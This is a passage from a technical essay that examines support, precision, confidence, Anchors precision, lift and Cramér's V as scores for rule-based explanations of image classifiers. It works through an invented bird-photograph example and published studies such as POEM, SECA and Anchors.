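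But 1% is a share, and the reliability of a rule depends on the number of images. The feeder is marked in exactly 1% of the 400 photographs, so it would pass POEM's filter. The next table gives the lower limit of the Wilson interval for a feature exactly at the threshold when all the images that contain it receive the same prediction. The table includes the set sizes from SECA's main experiments (300 images), a test of POEM's filter (1,500) and POEM's evaluation on rooms (4,500).

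| Images in the table | Images at 1% support | Lower limit when all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 44% |
| 400 | 4 | 51% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 80% |
| 4,500 | 45 | 92% |

A threshold of 1% is reasonable for POEM's 4,500 images, where it requires 45 images, but nearly useless for SECA's 300, where it requires only three. A minimum number of images would be a better safeguard than a minimum share.

Filtering also makes rule mining faster. Dadvar and colleagues ran their three rule-mining methods on 500 images per class, with and without the 1% filter. For the three kinds of room, the filter cut the number of features from 10 to 5 and the total running time from about 550 seconds to 10, without changing the rules. For coffee shops and restaurants, it cut the features from 11 to 3 and made the search 17 times faster, but without the rare features, two of the three methods found rules that carried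 less information about the predictions.

*Association Analysis* describes the same trade-off for shops. A high support threshold excludes expensive goods such as jewellery, which few customers buy but matter to the retailer, while a low one admits many pairs like milk and caviar, where one item is so common that it appears with everything. The equivalent for a classifier is a rare feature paired with a very common prediction, where high confidence may reflect only the prediction's base rate.

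The right threshold also depends on the number of classes. In SECA's task with tench, sharks and lobsters, a rule that combined the head, body and fin of the tench had the highest lift (confidence divided by the base rate of the class). Balayn and colleagues found this rule only when they set the minimum support below 0.2. If their software counted support over the whole rule, as is usual in this kind of search, a rule about one of three equal classes can have a support of at most 33%. A minimum of 0.2 then excludes any rule whose features are not marked together in at least 60% of the images of its class. With the ten bird species, the maximum support would be 10%, so the same threshold would exclude every rule.

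### The mix of classes

The support of a feature depends on both the classifier and the pictures in the test set. In the invented set, 124 photographs (31%) show gila woodpeckers. The method marked cactus in 78 of these (63%) and in 22 of the 276 photographs of other birds (8%). The overall support of 25% is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of photographs in each group.

Now suppose that birdwatchers elsewhere send in photographs of which only 5% show gila woodpeckers. The classifier is the same, and both it and the explanation method treat each kind of bird as before. The support of cactus becomes 0.05 × 63% + 0.95 × 8%, or about 11%. The other scores change too:

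| Score for the cactus | 31% gila woodpeckers | 5% gila woodpeckers |
|---|---|---|
| support | 25% | 11% |
| class support | 67% | 62% |
| confidence | 80% | 53% |

Class support hardly changes, because it already covers only woodpecker predictions. It falls slightly because more of those predictions are now mistakes, which have a cactus mark slightly less often. Confidence falls steeply because most of the cacti now appear with other birds.

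Because both research groups used balanced sets, a support of 25% in their results doesn't mean that the classifier will use the feature for a quarter of its users' photographs. Estimating that share would require a sample of the photographs users send.

The same arithmetic applies when a practitioner looks at only two classes, as most participants in the bird study preferred to do. If the method marks a feature in every gila woodpecker and in no other bird, the feature's support is 10% over ten balanced species and 50% over gila woodpeckers and one other species, even though the feature is equally important in both cases.

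### Rare features that matter and common ones that don't

Less experienced participants in the bird study dismissed some errors as too rare to be worth fixing. More experienced ones objected that an error may be rare only because of how someone collected the data, and may still do harm. One participant worked with X-rays, where a model can learn to use part of a pacemaker instead of the patient's anatomy. That person wanted to query such background features directly, which is better than waiting for them to appear near the top of a list sorted by support.

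Rare features can also explain single errors. In the bird study, the classifier mostly used red to predict pine grosbeak. It misclassified only one American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak, and participants who opened the image saw that the photograph's brightness had given it a red feature too. One image adds almost nothing to the support of red, and the global scores did not show the brightness.

Applying a minimum support to all the images can remove a feature that may help explain the errors. If a feature has marks in 3 of the 400 photographs, all of them errors, its overall support is 0.75%, so POEM would drop it. But its support among the 32 errors is 9%. It is therefore safer to choose which images to study before applying the threshold. The three photographs are worth inspecting, but they are too few to draw a conclusion about the classifier yet.

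The other end of the list has features that the method marks for every class. When Balayn and colleagues examined the classifier for women and men, they found grey in 59% of the female images and 68% of the male ones. Counting only grey backgrounds, the figures were 22% and 30%. Since the classes were about equal in size, the overall support of grey is about 64%, far above that of the cactus in the invented set. With only about 150 images in each class, the nine-point gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the rule "if grey, then male" has a confidence of only 54%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

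## Precision: how often predictions are right when the feature is used

The method marked cactus in a quarter of the invented bird photographs, but support gives no hint of how well the classifier does on them. Precision does. It is the share of correct predictions among the images in which the method marked the feature as used. Let r(f) be the number of images with a mark for feature f that the classifier gets right, and r(f, c) the number of those that it also assigns to class c. With n(f) and n(f, c) as before:

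precision(f) = r(f) / n(f)

class precision(f, c) = r(f, c) / n(f, c)

confidence(f, c) = n(f, c) / n(f)

Of the 100 cactus photographs, the classifier labels 80 as gila woodpeckers and is right on 72 of them. It is right on 14 of the other 20. The precision of cactus is therefore 86/100 = 86%, its class precision for gila woodpecker is 72/80 = 90%, and the confidence of "if cactus, then gila woodpecker" is 80/100 = 80%.

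These names are easy to mix up, partly because other people use them differently. POEM's interface shows class precision as "accuracy". In machine learning, the precision of a class usually means the share of correct predictions among all predictions of that class, which here is 106/120 = 88%, counting images with and without a cactus. One sentence in POEM's 2023 paper defines confidence as the share of images that do *not* get the class predicted by the rule. This is clearly a slip, since Dadvar and colleagues define it correctly in their evaluation.

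Anchors, a method that explains single predictions with rules, has its own definition of "precision". It keeps the parts of one picture named in a rule, replaces other parts, and measures how often the model's prediction stays the same.

| Quantity | What it compares | True labels needed? | Value for the cactus |
|---|---|---|---|
| precision | predictions and true labels, in all images with the mark | yes | 86% |
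| class precision | predictions and true labels, in images with the mark and the given predicted class | yes | 90% |
| confidence | predictions and the class named in the rule | no | 80% |
| precision in Anchors | predictions for altered copies and for the original image | no | requires new runs of the classifier |

Confidence and class precision can differ widely. If a classifier called every bird on a cactus a gila woodpecker, but only 20% of them were, the confidence would be 100% and the class precision 20%.

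### Is 86% good?

The classifier does worse on photographs with a cactus mark than on the rest. It is right on 86% of those with the mark and on 34 + 248 = 282 of the 300 without it, or 94%. Its accuracy on all photographs is 92%. Readers should compare any precision with the accuracy on images without the feature, just as they should compare confidence with the base rate of the class.

The 86% is also an average of two quite different figures. The classifier is right on 90% of the cactus photographs that it calls gila woodpeckers and on 70% of the others. The 70% comes from only 20 photographs, and its 95% Wilson interval is 48% to 85%. Class precision alone would suggest the opposite of the overall figure, because woodpecker predictions are right slightly more often with a cactus mark (90%) than without one (34/40 = 85%).

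Splitting the photographs by true label explains this.

| True label | Right, with cactus mark | Right, without cactus mark |
|---|---|---|
| gila woodpecker | 72 of 78 (92%) | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| another species | 14 of 22 (64%) | 248 of 254 (98%) |

When a cactus is marked in the image, the classifier is right more often about real gila woodpeckers and less often about other birds. We would expect this if cacti push the classifier towards "gila woodpecker", although something that tends to accompany cacti, such as desert light, could produce the same pattern. The overall precision obscures this pattern because the two effects partly cancel.

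For POEM's rule "if bed, then bedroom", confidence and class precision are both 99%, while the network's overall accuracy is 92.4%, so the rule's images are easier than average. For about 98% of images with a bed mark (99% × 99%), the network predicts "bedroom" and the dataset label agrees. Almost all the marked beds are in bedrooms, so any network that recognises bedrooms well would score highly on this rule, whether it uses the bed, the curtains or the lamp.

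### "Led to a correct prediction"

In the bird study's interface, Balayn and colleagues defined precision as the percentage of times the features "led to a correct prediction". In their example, the model used the cactus in 20 images and was right on 5 of them, a precision of 25%. The score counts correct predictions, but "led to" suggests that the cactus caused them. A classifier that recognised all five woodpeckers by their plumage would get the same 25% if the method had marked the cacti too.

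The wording matters most when people rank features by precision. Balayn and colleagues imagine a model that is right 20% of the time when it uses the pixels of a bird's breast and belly and 90% of the time when it uses those of a cactus. The model should ignore the cactus because it isn't part of the bird, but someone who takes these numbers as grades would conclude that the cactus is the better feature.

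Precision also becomes meaningless when users recompute it over only the right or only the wrong predictions, since every feature then gets 100% or 0%, respectively.

### A spurious feature can have perfect precision

Precision compares predictions with true labels, so it can't measure reliance, which concerns what the model would do if the feature changed. Take an extreme classifier that answers "gila woodpecker" whenever there is a cactus in the picture and "another species" otherwise. Suppose that the method marks every cactus, and test the classifier on 100 gila woodpeckers and 100 other birds. Its scores depend on where the cacti are:

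| Cacti appear with | Accuracy on all images | Precision of cactus | Accuracy without a cactus |
|---|---|---|---|
| every woodpecker, no other bird | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| half the woodpeckers, no other bird | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| every woodpecker, half the other birds | 75% | 67% | 100% |
| half the woodpeckers, half the other birds | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first line describes a test set with the same bias as the training set. A perfect classifier that used only plumage would also score 100% there, so we can't use the scores to tell it from one that ignores the bird. In one case from the bird study, the model had learned to recognise hooded mergansers by the water around them, and the test photographs had the same water.

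In the second line, half the woodpeckers appear without a cactus and the classifier gets all of those wrong, but the precision of cactus is still 100%. Precision covers only images with a cactus, and the new errors are all in images without one. Balayn and colleagues broke the cactus bias this way by including test photographs of gila woodpeckers with no cactus. This lowers the classifier's accuracy but doesn't by itself change the precision of cactus. If anything, cactus now looks like a better feature, because the classifier does so much worse without it.

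The precision can fall only if the test set includes other birds with cacti, as in the last two lines. Someone who suspects a spurious feature should therefore look for examples of the class without the feature and of the feature without the class, and check the accuracy on each group separately.

Precision has the same limitation for features that are relevant but incomplete. In the bird study, the model had learned that pine grosbeaks are red. This is true of the males, but the females are yellow, and the model often misclassified them as American goldfinches. A yellow female normally has no red mark, so misclassifying her doesn't lower the precision of the red feature.

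### When low precision is not the feature's fault

Low precision doesn't show that a feature is bad, either, because the images with the feature may be hard to classify. Dadvar and colleagues looked at the errors behind "if sofa, then living room" and found both bedrooms with a sofa in them and beds that looked like sofas. The first kind of error could mean that the network gives sofas too much weight, but even a network that weighs sofas sensibly could make the second.

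The labels may also be wrong. Among the 80 cactus photographs that the classifier calls gila woodpeckers, 8 count as errors. If 4 of those 8 birds were mislabeled gila woodpeckers, correcting the labels would raise class precision from 90% to 95% and precision from 86% to 90%, with no change to the model. If 12% of the labels in a test set were wrong, even a classifier that always named the right bird would score about 88%.

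Wrong labels can also raise precision, which is harder to notice. Dadvar and colleagues show four pictures with a shelf mark that the network classified as restaurants rather than coffee shops. One is a clear error. The other three are labelled restaurants too, but the researchers suspect that they may really be coffee shops. If so, three wrong predictions count as correct. A network that has learned its labellers' habits will tend to match their labels in the test set too.

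A low precision score is a reason to look at the images it was computed from. POEM has a button that shows the wrongly predicted ones, and seeing them is probably more useful than knowing the percentage.

### Why POEM's confidence may be too high

Confidence is calculated without true labels, so labelling errors don't affect it. But it depends on which images get a mark, and POEM's 2023 version assigns marks partly based on the prediction. What follows is an inference from the published method, not a finding of Dadvar and colleagues.

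The 2023 version discards evidence against the predicted class. If a bedroom image contains a sofa that counts against "bedroom", but the bed outweighs it and the network still predicts "bedroom", the sofa is not marked. The image is then left out when calculating the confidence of "if sofa, then living room", even though it is a counterexample to that rule.

Suppose a network responds to a sofa in each of 100 images. It classifies 80 of the images as living rooms and 20 as bedrooms, and in 15 of those 20 the sofa counted against the prediction. If POEM marks the other 85 images, the confidence is 80/85 = 94%. Over all 100 images, it would be 80%.

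The effect could be even stronger in ResNet-18, the network in the rooms experiment, which has only an averaging step and one layer of weights after its last convolutional block. If POEM takes its filters from the end of that block, a filter's gradient for each class is a fixed weight divided by a constant, whatever the image. A sofa filter with a positive weight for "living room" and negative weights for the other two classes could then produce marks only in images that the network classifies as living rooms. If it were the only sofa filter, the rule would have a confidence of 100% by construction.

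It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Several filters can share a name, and one filter can have positive weights for more than one class. The 2022 version of POEM used no gradients and still gave the bed rule a confidence of 99%, so the selection can't have produced that figure. In the 2023 experiment on rooms, the decision-tree rules had an average confidence of 0.91 with POEM and 0.94 with CNN2DT, which doesn't use gradients. These averages don't suggest a large inflation, but CNN2DT's rules also combined more features, which tends to raise confidence.

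This would be easy to check directly by calculating the confidence twice on the same images, with and without the gradient condition, and seeing whether the images that drop out mostly have other predicted classes. Precision would also be worth recalculating, because the network may be wrong more often than usual when it predicts "bedroom" even though a sofa counts against that class, and POEM would leave those errors out.

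### Precision in Anchors

The scores so far use unaltered images. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) instead alter an image, a sentence or a row of a table and check how the model responds. An anchor is a rule that holds for one input and almost determines the model's prediction.

Their first example is the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a model classifies as positive. The candidate rule is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. The method keeps these two words, replaces others at random with similar words of the same grammatical type, and runs the model on each new sentence. The precision of rule A is the probability that the prediction stays the same:

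prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D(z | A)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, and D(z | A) is the distribution of altered inputs that still satisfy rule A. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. This precision does not depend on the true labels, so an anchor can have a precision of 100% for a wrong prediction.

For images, the method divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and lays another image over the rest. For a photograph of a gila woodpecker on a cactus, it might keep the cactus, cover the bird with pieces of other photographs and find that the classifier still predicts "gila woodpecker" 97% of the time. That would be much better evidence of reliance than a precision of 86% in the ordinary sense, because the method actually changes the picture. It would show that the cactus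 is usually enough for the prediction, but not that it is necessary.

#### Finding an anchor

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, and estimating each rule's precision takes many runs of the model. The search therefore starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time.

At each step, the method has to find the best candidate rules in few runs of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull tests one altered input and wins if the prediction stays the same. In the simplest version, the method takes new samples for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and for its most promising rival, until the gap between the rival's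 upper bound and the leader's lower bound is small enough. The full version keeps the ten best rules at each step (a beam search), so one unlucky choice doesn't spoil the result.

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95 with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05. Among the anchors it finds, the method returns the one with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that the rule applies to an input drawn unconditionally from D. Shorter rules usually have greater coverage. The search always ends, because a rule that fixes every feature of the input is trivially an anchor, although its coverage is close to zero.

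High precision means little when a rule covers almost no inputs or all of them. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that a man earns more than $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change reverses the prediction, so the anchor needs nine of his twelve recorded characteristics and hardly applies to anyone else. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation of a software library that implements the method, warns that the search can return an empty rule when the classes are very unbalanced. If a model gives 97% of all altered inputs the same answer, an empty rule for that answer passes the 0.95 precision threshold. With that base rate, 97% precision would be no achievement for a longer rule either.

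#### What users did with anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine-learning course. The students saw some of a model's predictions, then one or two explanations, and had to predict the model's output for new cases. They could say "I don't know" and were asked to answer only when very confident. The researchers compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight.

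Two of the models worked on tables and predicted income and reoffending. The third answered questions about a picture, and the students saw it with two pictures. The next table gives the results after one explanation. ("Precision" acquires yet another meaning in this study, the share of the students' guesses about the model that were right.)

| | Income | Reoffending | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
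| Guesses that were right, no explanation | 54.8% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Guesses that were right, LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
| Guesses that were right, anchor | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% |
| Cases with a guess, LIME | 89.2% | 55.4% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| Cases with a guess, anchor | 43.1% | 24.6% | 31.9% | 27.3% |

Students were also faster with anchors than with LIME. For income, for example, they took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

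Precision was higher with anchors partly because students given an anchor guessed in only a quarter to two fifths of the cases. Multiplying precision by the share of cases in which they guessed suggests that, for income, students predicted the model correctly in about 43% of all cases with an anchor and 61% with LIME. The order is the same for the other three tasks. LIME users got more right in total, but they also made many confident mistakes, which are probably worse for debugging than answering "I don't know". After a second explanation, LIME had the higher precision for income, at 89.9% compared with 87.4% for anchors.

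None of the tasks involved an image classifier, and the anchors in the picture tasks were words in the question. The study therefore did not test how well people use rules about patches of an image.

### The precision of an anchor depends on the replacements

An anchor's precision depends on both the model and how the method alters the input. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues call their alterations "quite unrealistic". In some of their altered pictures, a beagle is under water or has a human body, yet the network still predicts "beagle" with more than 90% confidence. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies less on legs and dry land than people do. But they say the alterations are too crude for comparing explanations across images.

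David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, object more strongly. A picture with a patch of another photograph pasted into it is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may respond to it oddly, so they don't consider the resulting explanations trustworthy. They fill the gaps with a generative network, trained to produce pictures like those in the training set, and report that this can give smaller anchors with higher precision. Their approach is slower, though, and explaining a handwritten digit took almost 35 minutes with their basic method and 1.62 minutes with their fastest, compared with 0.08 minutes with pasted images.

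Realistic replacements also have a drawback when the data contain a spurious feature. If cacti appear only with gila woodpeckers in a generator's training data, the generator will tend to add a gila woodpecker next to any cactus. The classifier then gives the same answer because the bird is still there, so the cactus gets a high precision even if the classifier doesn't use it. Precision then becomes something like confidence again. Pasting in random photographs separates the cactus from the bird but produces strange pictures.

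The choice is often hidden in the software. Alibi's image version can either overlay another picture or fill each patch with its average colour, and its text version offers three ways to replace words. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, found that the official code doesn't draw samples as the original paper describes. It replaces each word outside the rule with a probability of one half, so about half of those words stay in place. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes the same discrepancy. The prediction is more likely to stay the same when more of the original is kept, so a precision of 95% means less with this sampling method.

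### Checking anchors with logic

Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". Taken literally, this claim covers every input that satisfies the rule, and a computer can check it for some models. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked it for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They translated the model into logical constraints and used a solver to search for an input that satisfies the rule but receives a different prediction.

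The researchers' example is a small model that sorts animals. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule "if no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, then reptile". A toad in the original dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The researchers' program can also repair rules. Here it produced a rule with six conditions, including a tail and no legs, and the model classifies every possible input that meets them as a reptile.

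They then checked the anchors for every distinct row of five datasets.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

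These figures are less damaging than they look, because they are based on a stricter standard than the one Anchors is designed to meet. A precision of 95% allows one exception in twenty. If a rule has exactly that precision, the chance of finding no exception among 100 random inputs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and a solver searches far more than 100. A counterexample refutes the phrase "do not matter", but it doesn't show that the rule's precision is below 95%.

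Some counterexamples are also inputs that could never occur, since the solver may combine features freely. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used background knowledge to rule out impossible combinations. Far more of the explanations from Anchors then passed, mostly above 60%, but in most datasets some still failed.

A fairer test is to measure the precision itself. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, estimates what share of the inputs that satisfy an anchor keep the model's prediction, using a program that approximately counts the solutions of a logical formula. The models are small neural networks whose weights and activations are only −1 or 1, because these translate into logic. Anchors' own estimates were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. This objection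 is more serious because it concerns the number that Anchors reports. However, counting gives every allowed combination of features the same weight, while Anchors samples from the data, where some combinations are more common than others, so the two figures could differ even if both were calculated perfectly.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a sufficient rule should guarantee. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a rule described as sufficient should pass a check over all inputs. This standard is right when one exception can do serious harm, or when someone may deliberately search for one. For a practitioner who wants to know what a bird classifier usually does with cacti, a rule that holds for 95% of plausible pictures is good enough, provided that the pictures really are plausible.

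Both views persist in more recent work. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares Anchors and another sampling method with explanations that a program has proved sufficient for a neural network. The sampling methods were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) also criticizes the lack of guarantees, and tries to make proven rules cover a range of values, as anchors usefully do, instead of a single case. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the original search by reusing and adapting earlier rules but keeps its definition of precision, so precision still depends on the replacements.

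Proof is harder to obtain for photographs, because Narodytska and colleagues need a logical description of which inputs are valid, and they note that this may not exist for images. No simple formula separates pictures of birds from noise. A more practical check for image classifiers is to calculate an anchor's precision with several kinds of replacement, such as random photographs, average colours and generated backgrounds. Suppose the anchor is a cactus. If the classifier still predicts "gila woodpecker" in 95% of cases with every kind of replacement, the result is unlikely to come from one odd way of filling the gaps. If it does so only with generated backgrounds, the first thing to check is whether the generator is adding woodpeckers to them.

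## Class typicality: how strongly a feature goes with a predicted class

Class typicality measures how strongly a feature is associated with the predicted classes. Suppose the method marks a wing in every photograph and the classifier is right on 92% of them. Wings then have a support of 100% and a precision of 92%, but their class typicality is zero because marking a wing does not help predict which bird the classifier will name. Class typicality is high for a feature that the method marks in nearly all the images of one predicted class and in few other images.

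### From people's ratings to counts

The term "typicality" comes from the psychology of concepts. Balayn and colleagues take it from Diederik Aerts, who uses it to mean the degree to which a concept goes with an observable property, such as an ambulance with a cross. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate on a scale how strongly the two go together.

In older work, typicality is a property of a category's members, as when people call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to list the attributes of things that others had rated for typicality. The higher a thing's rating, the more attributes it tended to share with other members of its category. They also hypothesized that the most typical members share the fewest attributes with other categories. They express both parts of the hypothesis in terms of cue validity,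 the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Feathers have a high cue validity for "bird", while eyes have a low one because cats and fish have them too.

Cue validity is the same kind of number as a rule's confidence, which is 80% for cactus and gila woodpecker. It depends on how broad the categories are. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argue that it is highest for basic categories like "chair", which is narrower than "furniture" and broader than "kitchen chair". Bird species are narrower than "bird" and share most of their attributes, so we should expect fewer highly typical features for them than for sharks and lobsters.

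SECA replaces people's ratings with counts over a classifier's predictions, which changes what "typical" means. In the bird study, Balayn and colleagues give wings as an example of a feature with *low* typicality because the model uses them for every class, although most people would call wings very typical of a woodpecker. "Distinctive" would be a better word for what the score measures. The score also describes the classifier, not the birds, so a cactus can be highly typical of the predicted class "gila woodpecker" even if ornithologists would disagree.

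### Chi-square and Cramér's V

SECA first tests whether a feature and the predicted class could be independent. In the invented set of 400 photographs, the classifier predicts gila woodpecker for 30%. If the cactus mark made no difference, it would predict gila woodpecker for 30 of the 100 photographs with the mark, but it does so for 80. The next table gives the actual counts, with the counts expected under independence in brackets.

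| | Predicted gila woodpecker | Predicted another class |
|---|---|---|
| cactus marked as used | 80 (30) | 20 (70) |
| cactus not marked | 40 (90) | 260 (210) |

The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count. With O for the actual (observed) count and E for the expected one:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 2500/30 + 2500/70 + 2500/90 + 2500/210 = 158.7

In a table of this size, an unrelated feature's chi-squared statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. SECA drops features that don't pass this test.

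Chi-square can't serve as a measure of strength because it grows with the number of images. With ten times as many photographs in the same proportions, it would be 1,587. Cramér's V corrects for this:

V = √( χ² / (n × (min(rows, columns) − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images. A feature is either marked or not, so the table always has two rows, which makes the term in the inner brackets 1. For the cactus, V = √(158.7/400) = 0.63, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

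A large dataset can make a weak association statistically significant. In SECA's task of telling women from men, grey was nine percentage points more common among the men, which gives a V of about 0.09. With 300 images, chi-square is about 2.6, which is not significant. With 3,000 images and the same proportions, it would be about 26, which is clearly significant, but V would still be about 0.09.

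V can also be calculated from the true labels instead of the predictions. The cactus mark appears in 78 of the 124 photographs of gila woodpeckers and in 22 of the 276 photographs of other birds, which gives a V of 0.59. The cactus is therefore associated slightly more strongly with the classifier's predictions than with the true species. The difference is too small to mean much with 400 photographs, but a large one would suggest that the classifier exaggerates an association in the data.

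### Lift, and other scores called typicality

Lift is a rule's confidence divided by the base rate of its class. For "if cactus, then gila woodpecker", the lift is 0.80/0.30 = 2.67, so the classifier predicts this species 2.67 times as often for photographs with a cactus mark as for photographs in general. A lift of 1 means no association, and a lift below 1 means the class is rarer with the feature than without it. For example, "if cactus, then another class" has a lift of 0.20/0.70 = 0.29.

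Soilis ranked rules by lift rather than confidence because confidence doesn't account for how common the class is. But lift can't exceed 1 divided by the class's base rate, which it reaches when every image with the feature is given that class (100% confidence). All features that appear only in images given that class therefore tie, however rare they are. In the task with tench, sharks and lobsters, the top 20 rules all had a lift of 3.19, because the network had predicted tench for about 31% of the images.

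A single mistaken mark can drop a feature out of such a tie. In an experiment with white date stamps on pictures of women, annotators marked a white year in 74 images of women and, by mistake, in one image of a man. The white year's lift was therefore 1.97 instead of 2, and it ranked eleventh, behind much rarer features with no mistaken marks. V handles the error better, giving the white year a score of 0.72.

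SECA uses "typicality" for V, lift, and the accuracy and frequency of a rule from a decision tree (a model that sorts images by a series of yes-or-no questions). These measures are on different scales and can rank features in opposite orders. The next table compares the cactus with the bird feeder. The method marked the bird feeder in only 4 of the 400 photographs, all of them predicted as gila woodpecker. Both tree rules have a single condition.

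| Score that SECA calls typicality | Possible range in this set | Cactus | Feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | 0 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| lift | 0 to 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| accuracy of a tree rule | 0% to 100% | 80% | 100% |
| frequency of a tree rule | 0 to 400 images | 100 | 4 |

The feeder scores higher than the cactus on lift and accuracy but lower on V and frequency. A tool that reports typicality should therefore label each value with the measure used. A value such as 2.67 must be a lift, but 0.8 could be a strong V, a high accuracy or a lift that indicates a negative association.

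### V has no sign

V measures how far the counts are from independence, but not in which direction. Swapping the two rows of the cactus table leaves chi-square unchanged, so "no cactus" also has a V of 0.63. In one of SECA's experiments, "hour" and "NOT hour" both scored 0.93.

The direction is easy to get wrong, as the SECA paper shows. In that experiment, Balayn and colleagues put a date on the pictures of women and a date with a time on those of men, so hours appeared only with men. Their discussion of the results, however, assigns "hour" to the female class and its absence to the male class. This is probably a slip, since the thesis assigns them correctly. A reader who had only the value of 0.93 could not notice the mistake, because that value fits either version.

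The bird study calls typicality a "correlation", so people may expect it to have a sign that shows the direction of the association. They can get the direction from class support instead, or from whether the lift is above or below 1. The cactus, for example, has far higher class support for gila woodpecker (67%) than for the other predictions (7%).

Soilis also tried a signed score. For each marked feature, he recorded the average intensity of the saliency map inside the annotator's box instead of a 1, and correlated these values with the two predicted classes. On the task of telling women from men, long hair scored −0.50 and short hair 0.45, close in size to their V values of 0.50 and 0.44.

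The intensities mattered more for vehicles, where the saliency maps were noisier. Annotators marked a window together with the side of the vehicle in 61% of the ambulances and 31% of the moving vans, which gives a V of 0.29. But where they marked this pair, the maps highlighted it more strongly in the vans, so the average intensities for the two classes were close and the correlation was not significant. V can't reflect this difference in intensity because it uses only the marks. However, the signed score works only for two classes, which is a serious limitation.

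### Rare features can't score high

V reaches 1 only if the method marks the feature in every image of a class and in no other image. When a feature is rarer than the class, V has a lower maximum. If p is the share of all images with the feature and q is the larger share with the predicted class, the maximum is

V_max = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

For the feeder, p is 0.01 and q is 0.30, so its maximum V is 0.15. It reaches that maximum because all four of its photographs were predicted as gila woodpecker. SECA reports only features with a V of at least 0.2, so it would leave the feeder out whatever the classifier predicted for those photographs. In this set, a feature must be marked in at least 7 of the 400 photographs to be able to reach 0.2. Even the cactus could not score more than 0.88.

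The same effect appears in real data. Soilis lists three features of lobsters that annotators never marked in an image of a tench or a shark:

| Feature | Share of lobster images | V |
|---|---|---|
| claw | 80% | 0.85 |
| brown claw | 21% | 0.39 |
| spotted claw | 4% | 0.17 |

All three are equally exclusive to lobsters and differ only in how common they are. For a feature that appears in a share s of the examples in one of k equally large classes and in no other class, the formula for V reduces to √(s(k − 1)/(k − s)). With three classes this gives 0.85, 0.39 and 0.16, almost exactly the reported values. So when a feature appears in only one class, V effectively measures its class support.

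Soilis concludes that features with a V of 0.2 or lower are probably accidents of the sample. This is a reasonable guess for features found in only a handful of images, and it prevents many false alarms. But the cut-off also removes rare features that have good evidence behind them. If the method marked a feature in 40 of 4,000 photographs and the classifier predicted gila woodpecker for all 40, chance would be a very poor explanation, but V would be only 0.15. With a dataset of that size, it makes more sense to use the significance test to judge whether an association is due to chance, and to use V only to rank the features that pass.

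### V depends on the classes in the comparison

The practitioners in the bird study could calculate typicality over all ten species or over a pair of them, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the classifier assigns 100 photographs to each of the ten species. The method marks a white wing bar in 5 of the photographs predicted as species B and in 90 of those predicted as each of the other nine species, including species A.

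| Comparison | Share of images with a wing bar | V |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% and 5% | 0.85 |
| A against the nine others | 90% and 81% | 0.07 |
| B against the nine others | 5% and 90% | 0.66 |
| all ten species at once | 5% to 90% | 0.66 |

The classifier and the photographs are the same in every row. The value of 0.85 is the right one for explaining why the classifier confuses A with B. For explaining how it recognises A among all ten species, the right value is 0.07, and using 0.85 here would badly overrate the wing bar. The third row also shows the problem with a score that has no plus or minus sign, because the wing bar gets a high typicality for B, the one species that hardly ever has it.

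Restricting the images to errors also changes V. Among the 32 errors in the invented set, the classifier predicted gila woodpecker for 8 of the 14 with a cactus mark and for 6 of the 18 without one. V drops from 0.63 to 0.24, and chi-square is only 1.8, so SECA would no longer report the cactus. The cactus may still be related to the errors, because with only 32 images even a fairly strong association can fail the test.

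### Small samples push V up

V can't be negative, so chance differences between classes always raise it. For a feature that has nothing to do with the predictions, the average of χ²/n is

(rows − 1)(columns − 1) / (n − 1)

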